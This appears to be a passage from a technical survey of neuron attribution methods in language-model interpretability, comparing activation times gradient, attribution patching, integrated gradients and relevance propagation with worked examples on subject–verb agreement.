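For the prompt *The keys on the cabinet*, let $F$ be the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*. One neuron has an activation of 10 in both the plural and the singular sentence and a gradient of 0.3. Another has an activation of 3 in the plural sentence, 1 in the singular, and a gradient of 0.5. Activation times gradient gives 3 for the first neuron and 1.5 for the second, while attribution patching gives 0 and −1. The two scores rank the neurons in opposite orders by magnitude because activation times gradient estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, and attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing its activation with the one from the singular sentence.

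The output weights enter through the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = w_{\text{out}} \cdot g$$

A backward pass from $F$ computes $g$ at every layer and token position, so each neuron then needs only a dot product. A neuron whose output weights are all zero gets a score of zero, however selective it is. The scale and sign of a gated neuron's activation are arbitrary and can distort raw differences in activation, but they don't affect this score because the gradient changes to compensate.

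Activation times gradient takes one forward and one backward pass for all the neurons, and attribution patching also needs a second forward pass to get the alternative activations. Real interventions need a separate run for each neuron activation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number of these activations at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. *Weight Patching* (2026), which swaps weights instead of activations, reports a similar gap. Measuring every neuron exactly took between 100,000 and a million seconds, or roughly one to twelve days, while the gradient approximation took a few tens of seconds at most.

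Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to estimate every neuron's effect on the output, then measure the effects of the top-ranked neurons exactly. The exact measurements show which of those estimates were too high. But a neuron whose estimate is wrongly close to zero may never be measured, so underestimates are the more serious errors.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient can be close to zero even though a neuron has a large effect. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation. At $a = 6$ the probability is 0.998 and the curve is nearly flat, with a gradient of 0.0025. Activation times gradient gives 0.015, but zeroing the neuron would lower the probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.498.

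Saturation is also a reason to score a neuron's activation rather than the input to its nonlinearity. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input of −1 on the original sentence and 2 on the alternative. ReLU is flat at −1, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero, and so is the estimate. The activation changes from 0 to 2, and if $F$ has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to the activation, the estimate is 1. Kramár and colleagues use the activation for this reason, although a real intervention would give the same result with either.

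The AtP\* paper found that saturation causes many underestimates in attention. An attention head compares queries with keys and converts the results into attention weights through a softmax function, which is nearly flat when one position already receives almost all the attention. For each swapped query or key, the improved method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The fix applies only when the swapped unit is a query or key, so an MLP neuron that affects the output through a saturated head in a later layer can still get too low a score.

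Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\tilde a$ to the actual activations:

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\bigl(\tilde a + \alpha(a - \tilde a)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The baseline can be zero, a mean or the activations on another input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ points on the path. In the saturated example, with a baseline of zero and the gradient taken at the end of each step, 5 steps give 0.35 and 20 steps give 0.46, compared with the true effect of 0.498. A variant called expected gradients takes the gradient at random points on the path instead. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its baseline methods.

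The scores of all the units on the path add up to $F(a) - F(\tilde a)$, a property called completeness. If only one neuron moves along the path, its score must therefore equal the whole difference, which is the effect of ablating it to the baseline. A single ablation run gives this number, so there is little point in computing 20 gradients to get it. Even for attention heads, which are far fewer than neurons, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that scoring each one separately with 10 steps would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models of 8 billion parameters or more.

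To reduce computation, researchers can move many neurons, or the whole input, along the path together, so that $m$ passes are enough to score all of them. But the scores may then not match the effects of ablating each neuron alone. Suppose six neurons each have an activation of 1, and $F$ is their sum up to a maximum of 2. Zeroing any one of them leaves $F$ at 2, and activation times gradient correctly gives each a score of 0. If all six rise together from a baseline of zero, $F$ reaches its maximum a third of the way along the path, so each neuron gets a score of 1/3. The second score is more useful for finding a redundant group, even though it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of removing one neuron.

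Dai and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients to look for "knowledge neurons", which are supposed to help a model recall particular facts, though later work disputes this interpretation. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to look for neurons that favour true answers on any subject. They gave models questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit common falsehoods. Each question came with a true and a false answer, labelled A and B in random order. Using integrated gradients with 20 steps, they scored each neuron's contribution to the probability of the true answer's letter and to that of the false answer's letter, then subtracted the second score from the first.

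The subtraction removes neurons that merely make the model answer with a letter, since these raise both probabilities. It adds little when the two letters already take up nearly all the probability, because anything that raises one must lower the other by about the same amount. The random order matters more, because without it a neuron that always favours A could be mistaken for a truth neuron if the true answer was usually A.

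Li and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly. They kept a unit if, on at least 40% of those questions, its score difference was large enough relative to the highest for that question. They selected the units on half the data and ran the statistical tests on the other half. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they selected 37 units, which could be in attention or MLP layers. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 62% to 43%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the intervention must have done more than remove information, perhaps by favouring false answers or disrupting the answer format. The researchers also adjusted the score threshold by hand for each model, and their guidance for adjusting it refers to how suppression affects performance, so the size of the drop may partly reflect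 that tuning.

### Replacing the gradient at nonlinearities

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it uses special rules to divide credit at each operation. AttnLRP and RelP are versions for transformers. Arora and colleagues describe both as modifications of input times gradient that change the backward pass through particular components. The score is still an activation multiplied by a sensitivity, but the sensitivity is no longer the true gradient.

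Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use RelP to rank neurons for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of research models. In the backward pass, each nonlinearity stays frozen at its value from the forward pass, so that the model becomes locally linear. For an activation function $\phi$ with input $z$, this amounts to the following replacement:

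$$\phi'(z) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\phi(z)}{z}$$

Similarly, a normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, becomes division by a fixed number.

The GELU function, a smooth relative of ReLU, shows why the replacement can help. At an input of −0.75, its output is −0.17 and its slope is almost zero. If an earlier neuron supplied all of that input, its attribution under the true gradient would be almost zero too. The frozen coefficient is 0.227, so the rule attributes 0.227 × −0.75 = −0.17 to the neuron, which is its full contribution. But if the neuron supplied only half of the input, the rule would attribute −0.085 to it, although removing it would change the output by only 0.037. The rule would then overstate the neuron's effect by more than a factor of two.

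Gated neurons need another rule because they multiply two quantities. If the gate term is 3 and the input term is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each term by its gradient assigns credit of 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, for a total of 12, which is twice the activation. AttnLRP and RelP correct this by halving each term's credit.

Normalisation may be less of a problem than these rules suggest. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares the standard GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation layers. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the version without them. The test swapped activations in the residual stream, which is a much larger change than altering one neuron, so normalisation is unlikely to be the main source of error for neurons either.

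A backward rule that is useful for finding groups of components may estimate individual effects badly. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a related method that changes how the backward pass treats attention. Its estimates for individual components were significantly worse than plain attribution patching's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM is meant to identify connections that preserve behaviour when kept together, so poor estimates of individual effects are not necessarily a failure. Yao and colleagues treat RelP scores only as hypotheses and test the highest-ranked neurons by intervention.

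### Effects that cancel

A neuron affects the output directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through the later layers that respond to it. If these effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can make the neuron appear to have little or no effect. For example, if a neuron's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

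Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, the second change in AtP\*. For each layer in turn, they block the gradient that passes through that layer's contribution to the residual stream and recompute all the scores. They add up each neuron's absolute scores and divide by the number of layers minus one, because blocking a neuron's own layer always gives a score of zero. Suppose that in a 36-layer model, the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an absolute score of 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.1. The result is 13.4/35, or about 0.38. This is still too low, but it is nearly four times the original score, so the neuron is more likely to be chosen for exact measurement.

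GradDrop requires an extra backward pass for each layer. In Pythia-12B, it sharply improved the ranks of the most underestimated neurons on a prompt about which country a city is in. It was less useful for averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Such fixes don't guarantee that every important neuron gets a high score, so AtP\* also checks the neurons ranked below the top. The researcher swaps the activations of many random subsets of these neurons. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the neuron's own effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on the largest effect that the ranking missed. The check would miss the redundant neurons in the earlier example if the subsets rarely contained enough of them to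 change the output.

### Curvature

Even without saturation or cancellation, the gradient may change between $a$ and $a'$, for instance when a neuron raises both the gate and the input of a later neuron, which multiplies them. Suppose $F = a^2/4$, and the activation is 1 on the original sentence and 5 on the alternative. The swap raises $F$ from 0.25 to 6.25, an effect of 6. The gradient is 0.5 at the original activation, so attribution patching gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. Using the gradient at the alternative activation, 2.5, gives 10. The estimated size of the effect is therefore five times larger when the swap goes from the alternative to the original.

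The missing part is mostly the second term of the Taylor expansion. Here the second derivative is 0.5, so the term is ½ × 16 × 0.5 = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly 6. For units with several values, such as the output of an attention head, the term becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\, \delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang compute this term with one additional backward pass. They also divide its size by the size of the linear estimate to get a reliability score, which is 2 in the example, meaning that the correction is twice as large as the estimate itself. In Pythia-410M, flagging everything with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged many good estimates, since only 36% of the flagged ones were that bad.

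Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times as large. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them much worse. Most of these errors therefore come from how later layers respond to the neuron.

The correction reduces the error much more on some tasks than on others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error on the five most influential components was 19.8% for indirect-object identification, where the model must work out which of two people is receiving something. The second-order term reduced it to 8.4%, and splitting the swap into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. For recalling facts, five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot on indirect-object identification and doubled the error, although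 five steps brought it below the original level.

The correction also reduced errors by only 2% to 7% for the activations of MLP neurons, compared with 56% to 67% for their inputs (the numbers entering the nonlinearity). Someone ranking MLP neurons by activation therefore gains little from it.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of neurons exactly and adds the median error to every unmeasured neuron's estimate. It uses its remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements in each tested MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when all the measurements went to the neurons with the largest estimates.

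This makes the numbers more accurate but has little effect on the ranking. Adding the same amount to the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons doesn't change their signed order, and both procedures already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The experiment also shows how much attribution patching's accuracy varies with the task. To reduce the total error to 1% of the total size of the effects in a layer of 14,336 neurons, the researchers had to check 32 neurons exactly for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect-object identification and 5,664 for recalling facts.

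Averaging over more prompts may not remove the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that attention heads tend to have similar errors across prompts for the same task. By learning those errors from a few prompts, they cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for recalling facts. But the same approach raised the error by 52% for indirect-object identification in one of the two models tested, so the approach needs checking on each task.

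Even perfect estimates of individual effects would not show how neurons behave in combination. Matryoshka Attribution instead learns a ranking. At each training step, Arora and colleagues choose a random number $k$, keep roughly the $k$ top-ranked units and move the others towards their activations on the alternative input. They adjust the scores so that the model is more likely to keep its original answer. Because $k$ varies, the ranking has to work for every number of kept units. They used 5,000 training steps for their MLP neuron experiments, so the method takes far more computation than a single backward pass, but less than testing every neuron separately in a large model.

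### Direct contributions to token probabilities

It is also possible to ignore later layers and read off what a neuron adds to the prediction directly. The model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the normalised final residual stream with that token's output vector, $u_t$. If normalisation stays fixed and the factor from it is left out, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit is

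$$a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)$$

A neuron with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 for *are* adds 2 to the logit for *are*. Computing the score requires no backward pass.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) base their score on log-probabilities, comparing the prediction with and without the neuron's contribution. In symbols, with $h$ for the residual stream to which the neuron adds its output and $t$ for the predicted token:

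$$\log p(t \mid h + a\,w_{\text{out}}) - \log p(t \mid h)$$

The probabilities come from applying the model's final normalisation and output vectors to the stream at that layer, as if no later layers existed.

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) use a similar calculation to find neurons for a whole concept, such as hate speech, in GPT-2 Large. They average the final-layer representations of 2,000 hateful sentences into a single vector and feed it to the model as if it were a token. For each neuron, they zero its output weights, read the prediction at that layer and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. This takes one calculation per neuron instead of one per neuron for every sentence. But the model never received such an averaged vector in training, so its neurons may not respond to it as they do to real sentences. Also, because the method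 adds up absolute changes, a neuron that suppresses hateful words can rank as highly as one that promotes them.

A direct score misses everything a neuron does through later layers, which is a serious limitation for subject–verb agreement. In *The keys on the cabinet*, the model predicts the verb at *cabinet*. An MLP neuron active at *keys* cannot write to that position, so its direct effect on the verb is zero. It can affect the verb only if a later attention head moves the information to *cabinet*. Yet Yao and colleagues look for agreement neurons at the subject, because that is where the model first detects grammatical number. Direct scores are better suited to neurons in the last few layers, at the position where the model makes its prediction.

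### Choosing what to measure

The choice of output quantity largely determines which neurons score highest. If a neuron adds 2 to the logits of both *are* and *is*, it contributes 2 to the logit of *are* but 0 to the difference between the two logits. It also raises the log-probability of *are* somewhat, because it takes probability away from words that aren't verbs. The logit difference is therefore best for studying grammatical number, whereas the log-probability also picks out neurons that help the model predict a verb of any kind.

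The choice of output quantity also affects accuracy. In the saturated example, the probability levelled off, but the logit was $a$ itself. Using the logit as the output quantity would have given a gradient of 1 and an exact estimate, so the error came entirely from converting the logit to a probability. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference may favour attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits. They still use the log-probability for their main results because a logit difference depends on which wrong answer is chosen for comparison, and some prompts have several plausible answers.

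The baseline determines what counts as a contribution. A neuron at its baseline always scores zero, even if being at its baseline affects the output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on *The key on the cabinet* and 3 on *The keys on the cabinet*, where it promotes *are*. On the singular sentence, activation times gradient scores it zero. Attribution patching uses the difference of 3 between the two sentences, so it can show that the model predicts *is* partly because this neuron is inactive.

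Each neuron also has a separate score at every token position. Adding up these scores gives longer prompts more chances to produce a high total. It can also hide a neuron that promotes *are* at one position and *is* at another, because its scores can cancel out. Scoring a single position, as Yao and colleagues do at the subject, avoids both problems but requires knowing which position to score, and a neuron that ranks highly at one position can rank much lower at the next.

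Whether to keep the sign of the attribution score depends on the purpose of the ranking. Yao and colleagues want neurons that support the correct verb, so they rank from the most positive score to the most negative, which puts neurons that reduce support for it at the bottom. Kramár and colleagues use absolute values, since a strong influence in either direction makes a neuron causally important.

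With many prompts, the score also depends on whether the researcher takes the absolute value before or after averaging. A neuron that raises $F$ by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others scores 2 if the absolute value is taken before averaging and 0 if it is taken after. Kramár and colleagues take it before, so that opposite effects don't cancel. But random errors don't cancel either, so a neuron with no real effect but noisy estimates gets a positive score.

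Averages of either kind favour neurons that are active on many prompts. A neuron that contributes 10 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the others averages 0.1, which ranks it below a neuron that contributes 0.2 on every prompt. If the first neuron handles irregular plurals such as *mice*, a ranking over ordinary sentences will place it too low, even if the estimate for each sentence is exact.

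## Which neurons each kind of score picks out

Attribution patching contains a selectivity score. Let $a_{\text{pl}}$ be a neuron's activation on the plural sentence of a minimal pair and $a_{\text{sg}}$ its activation on the singular one. With the subtraction in the order that gives a positive score to neurons supporting the plural verb, the formula is

$$\underbrace{(a_{\text{pl}} - a_{\text{sg}})}_{\text{selectivity}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}}_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

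The first factor is the simplest selectivity score, applied to a single pair, and the second is the gradient. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) explain the method using the same two factors in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

Activation times gradient keeps the sensitivity factor but has no contrast, because the singular sentence doesn't appear in it. Writing $g$ for the gradient, the two attribution scores are related by

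$$a_{\text{pl}}\,g = (a_{\text{pl}} - a_{\text{sg}})\,g + a_{\text{sg}}\,g$$

The last term gives the neuron credit for activation that it would also have had on the singular sentence.

The factorisation holds exactly for one pair but not for averages over many pairs. Suppose a neuron's activation difference is 2 on half the pairs, where its gradient is 0.5, and −2 on the other half, where its gradient is −0.5. Its mean difference is 0, so a difference in means would miss it, but its attribution patching score is 1 on every pair. This could happen if a later component reverses the neuron's effect in some types of sentence.

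### Four neurons, three rankings

The table shows four invented neurons on the prompt *The keys on the cabinet*. $F$ is the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*.

| Neuron | Plural activation | Singular activation | Gradient | Difference | Attribution patching | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | **1.0** | 1.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | **4.0** | 0.08 | 0.08 |
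| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | **2.5** |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

Each score ranks a different neuron first. B has the largest difference because its activation depends most on whether the subject is plural. This difference doesn't predict the result of any ablation, and replacing B's activation with its value for a singular subject would lower $F$ by only about 0.08.

Attribution patching ranks A first. It estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation, so replacing A's activation with its singular value should lower $F$ by about 1.0. Activation times gradient ranks C first. It estimates the effect of zero ablation, so setting C's activation to zero should lower $F$ by about 2.5. Replacing C's activation with its singular value would have no effect, since the two values are the same. Both estimates assume that the gradient stays constant.

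For mean ablation, the ranking depends on the reference set. If the set has equal numbers of these plural and singular sentences, the mean is halfway between the two activations, so the predicted effect is half the attribution patching score and the ranking is A, D, B, C. If the set is ordinary text, where C's average activation might be 1, the predicted effect for C is (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, which could easily put C first again.

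### Detectors and the neurons that use them

B is a detector whose signal the model hardly uses for this task. The English neurons that LAPE picked in Llama-3.1-8B may be real examples of such detectors, since altering them did not harm English predictions. A neuron with a low gradient for one output can still be useful for others. For example, B might help the model predict the word right after *keys*, which a score based on *are* and *is* would not measure.

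A neuron can both detect whether a subject is singular or plural and affect the verb's form. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) describe one such neuron in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, number 2069 in layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2B. An attention head writes the subject's number along a single direction in the residual stream, and the neuron responds to that direction. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes plural verb forms and suppresses singular ones. When its activation is negative, as it is after singular subjects, it does the opposite. It has the same effect on the Spanish verbs they tested.

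For a neuron like this, an activation of zero is midway between the two answers. Suppose its activation is 2 on the plural sentence and −2 on the singular one, with a gradient of 0.5. Zeroing it on the plural sentence removes its support for *are*, which gives a predicted drop of 1. Swapping in the singular activation also adds support for *is*, which gives a predicted drop of 2. Activation times gradient would therefore underrate this neuron compared with one whose activation goes from 2 to 0.

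Yao and colleagues found a chain of such neurons in Pythia-1B. Starting from neurons with high attribution scores and a few picked by other methods, they built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and the researchers describe them as plural detectors. They are highly active on plural subjects, but no more active on singular subjects than on words that aren't nouns. The attention head carries the subject's number to the position just before the verb, where the other eight neurons act on it.

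Some of those eight neurons promote the correct verb and others oppose it, a difference that shows in the sign of an attribution score but not in a selectivity score.

The circuit accounts for most of the model's preference for the correct verb. Normally, the correct verb's log-probability exceeded the wrong verb's by an average of 3.48. Replacing the activations of the 18 neurons and the head with their averages reduced this gap to 0.76. Replacing them with the activations from the other sentence changed the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 that the model produces on that sentence. On 80 minimal pairs based on Wikipedia sentences, the same swap moved the gap 82% of the way. The researchers chose the circuit partly by hand and say that it isn't the complete mechanism, so it may leave out other neurons that carry grammatical number.

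The number of top-ranked neurons needed to account for an effect also depends on how long the model has trained. About 2,000 steps into training, Yao and colleagues needed roughly 555 of the top-ranked neurons at the subject to account for half of the agreement effect. At the end of training they needed about 31, although the model's accuracy had changed little.

### Weak selectivity, strong effect

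D responds only slightly to number, but $F$ is very sensitive to D, so attribution patching ranks D above B. D's small difference could be due only to the scale of its weights. If D is a gated neuron, rescaling them could raise the difference to 4.0, the same as B's, without changing D's attribution patching score.

A researcher therefore needs a score that doesn't depend on scale, such as the t-statistic, to show that a neuron is only weakly selective. If the standard deviation of D's activation across sentences is 2, a difference of 0.4 is only a fifth of a standard deviation.

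Neurons with very general functions are good candidates for this type. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found "token frequency neurons" in the last layer of Pythia-410M, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One of them lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. If *is* is more common than *are* in the training data, this neuron favours *are* whenever it is active, even if the subject is singular. It would therefore have a gradient for agreement, but its activation probably differs little between singular and plural sentences, so a selectivity score for number would rank it low.

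### Always-on neurons

C is equally active on both sentences. If it also had similar effects on most other prompts, it would be an always-on neuron, like the four that Shilov and colleagues kept when testing their group of *an* neurons.

*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern in activations alone when it compared the 500 most active neurons in a layer across subject areas. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons. In layers 15 and 25, the overlap was high mainly between similar subjects, and in layer 35 it increased again overall. A list of the most active neurons in an early layer would therefore reveal little about the subject. But large activations don't imply influence, so this overlap doesn't show that the neurons are always-on.

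Activation times gradient can still find neurons for a particular task. Shilov and colleagues tested it in Llama-3.1-8B on 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. Feucht and colleagues had learned which directions in the model's activations control the answer, then selected neurons whose output weights point in those directions. Some of these neurons also help with questions about hours, months and weekdays.

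Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by the average size of activation times gradient over 256 prompts of each kind, without comparing the scores with those from other prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. At least half of each top 40 were not on the earlier list. Some of these may be arithmetic neurons that the earlier method missed, and others may be always-on neurons. Comparing the rankings with one from unrelated prompts would help tell them apart.

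### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons change how confident a model is while hardly affecting which token it prefers. Stolfo and colleagues studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 Small and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their output weights are unusually large but point in directions that directly affect almost no token's logit. They increase the size of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logits.

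Suppose the residual stream has a size of 3 and the logit of *are* is 5 higher than the logit of *is*. An entropy neuron with an activation of 4 adds a vector of size 4 at right angles to the stream, which increases the total size to 5. The logit difference falls to 5 × 3/5 = 3. The model still prefers *are*, but the odds fall from about 148:1 to 20:1.

The direct-contribution score for this neuron is zero, since the neuron's output doesn't contribute to either logit. The true gradient does detect the effect. With these numbers,

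$$F = \frac{15}{\sqrt{9 + a^2}}$$

and at $a = 4$ the gradient is −0.48. Activation times gradient is −1.92, close to the neuron's actual effect of −2. However, the gradient is zero at $a = 0$. If the neuron is inactive on the original sentence and active on the alternative, attribution patching with the gradient from the original sentence will miss it. RelP, which Yao and colleagues use, will miss the neuron at any activation because it treats the normalisation as division by a fixed number.

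Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's loss both normally and with the final normalisation's divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

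An entropy neuron's ranking depends heavily on the contrast. If the model is equally confident about singular and plural verbs, the neuron's activation should be similar in both sentences, and attribution patching will give it a score near zero. Activation times gradient can give it a large negative score on each sentence.

A different contrast can make the same neuron look highly selective. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model became much more confident during the repeat, and among last-layer neurons, the entropy neurons' activations changed the most. A selectivity score comparing repeated with new text would therefore rank them highly. One of these neurons was making the model less certain of the copied token, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from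 rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the prediction fell by up to 70%, so the model became even more confident. A researcher who saw only the selectivity score might instead conclude that the neuron helps the model copy.

### When the baseline makes no difference

Activation times gradient and attribution patching picked out nearly the same neurons in Pythia-1B, although the four-neuron example suggests that their lists should be quite different. Yao and colleagues scored neurons for subject–verb agreement on 400 minimal pairs, once with the activation itself and once with the difference in activation between the two sentences, using RelP's modified gradient both times. The two scores ranked the top 50 neurons identically, and their top 1,024 had 944 neurons in common.

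The design of the dataset probably explains much of this agreement. The pairs are balanced, so the original sentence is plural half the time and singular half the time, and $F$ is always the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. A neuron that promotes *are* therefore gets a positive gradient on plural sentences and a negative one on singular sentences. If these gradients are $g$ and $-g$, the average of activation times gradient is

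$$\frac{a_{\text{pl}}\,g - a_{\text{sg}}\,g}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{pl}} - a_{\text{sg}})\,g$$

This is half the attribution patching score, so the ranking is the same. C contributes 2.5 on plural sentences and −2.5 on singular ones, so its average is 0. The formula itself doesn't contrast plural with singular sentences, but averaging over a balanced set of them does.

In practice, the two gradients may not be equal and opposite. If C's gradient were 0.5 on plural sentences and −0.3 on singular ones, its average attribution score would be 5 × (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.5. C would then tie with A, even though C's activation never changes.

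RelP may also have brought the two rankings closer together. A neuron with a constant activation could support the correct verb in both sentences by amplifying whatever number signal is present. Both of its contributions would be positive, so they wouldn't cancel, but its attribution patching score would be zero. This amplification has to work through later activation functions, attention weights or normalisation. Yao and colleagues hold all of these fixed in the backward pass, so neither of their scores can detect it.

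The choice of baseline matters more without this kind of balance. If a researcher used only plural sentences, C would rank first again. Taking absolute values before averaging has the same effect, because 2.5 and −2.5 no longer cancel. Choosing an output quantity that doesn't depend on the contrast also has this effect. For example, a neuron that promotes verbs in general will raise Shilov and colleagues' log-probability of the most likely token on both singular and plural sentences.

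In Yao and colleagues' experiments, changing the gradient made a much bigger difference than changing the baseline. Their main ranking leaves out effects that pass through other MLP layers. When they included those effects, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did, so the two rankings differed mostly further down the list. The 18 neurons in their final circuit were among the top 35 in both rankings.

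### Input and output scores for features

Research on sparse autoencoders similarly separates detection from effect. Its units are learned features, so the results may not hold for neurons. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's output vector promotes most.

The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt *In my experience,* and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

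$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is the increase in this value.

One feature in layer 8 activates on the word *primary* and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat *school*, as if the previous word had been *primary*. So the feature affects the output, but not by promoting the tokens on its list. A feature in layer 22, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, makes the model write about hair.

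Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. They note that earlier work found a similar pattern in neurons, where those that promote coherent sets of tokens appear after about the midpoint of the model.

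Few features scored highly on both measures, but this doesn't mean that selective units rarely affect the output. The input score measures something narrower than selectivity, because it can be high only if a feature activates on the same tokens it promotes. A feature that activated only on plural subjects and promoted plural verbs would be perfectly selective and useful for subject-verb agreement, but its input score would be 0.

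The output score helps choose features for steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its text towards a concept. Arad and colleagues measured how often the steered text contained tokens from a feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5–0.6 tokens per text to 1.1–1.4. Keeping the same number of random features made no significant difference. The output score and this test use the same token list, so some improvement was likely.

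A separate benchmark also rated whether the text was fluent and followed the instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over previously published results for sparse autoencoders. Filtering improved their own results by less, from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it.

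## Are selective neurons the ones a model depends on?

Researchers often treat a selective neuron as an important one. If a neuron fires on plural subjects and stays silent on singular ones, it seems natural to conclude that the model uses it to choose the verb. But this conclusion needs three premises:

1. The neuron responds to the property itself, and not to something that tends to accompany it.
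2. Later layers use that response for the task in question.
3. No other neurons supply the same signal.

A selectivity score is evidence for the first premise only. Removing a neuron has no effect if later layers don't use its signal, but the same can happen when the model was using the neuron and other neurons carry the same signal. An experimenter who ablates one neuron and sees no damage can't tell which is the reason.

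Removing a whole group of selective neurons helps because it also removes any substitutes within the group. Another option is to replace the neurons' activations with those from the other kind of input, which can show that later layers use a signal even when substitutes exist. In the BERT study of machine-written text, this kind of test showed that the classifier used units it could easily do without.

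Even clear damage is weak evidence for the first premise, because a neuron that responds to plural subjects may be important for some unrelated reason. To support the premise, the damage also has to be concentrated on inputs or tasks that involve grammatical number.

### Early tests in image networks

Most of the early tests used convolutional networks that classify images, so they are only indirect evidence about transformers. A unit in these networks is usually a feature map, which is the output of one filter applied at every position in the image. The property for which selectivity is measured is usually the image's class, such as *bedroom*.

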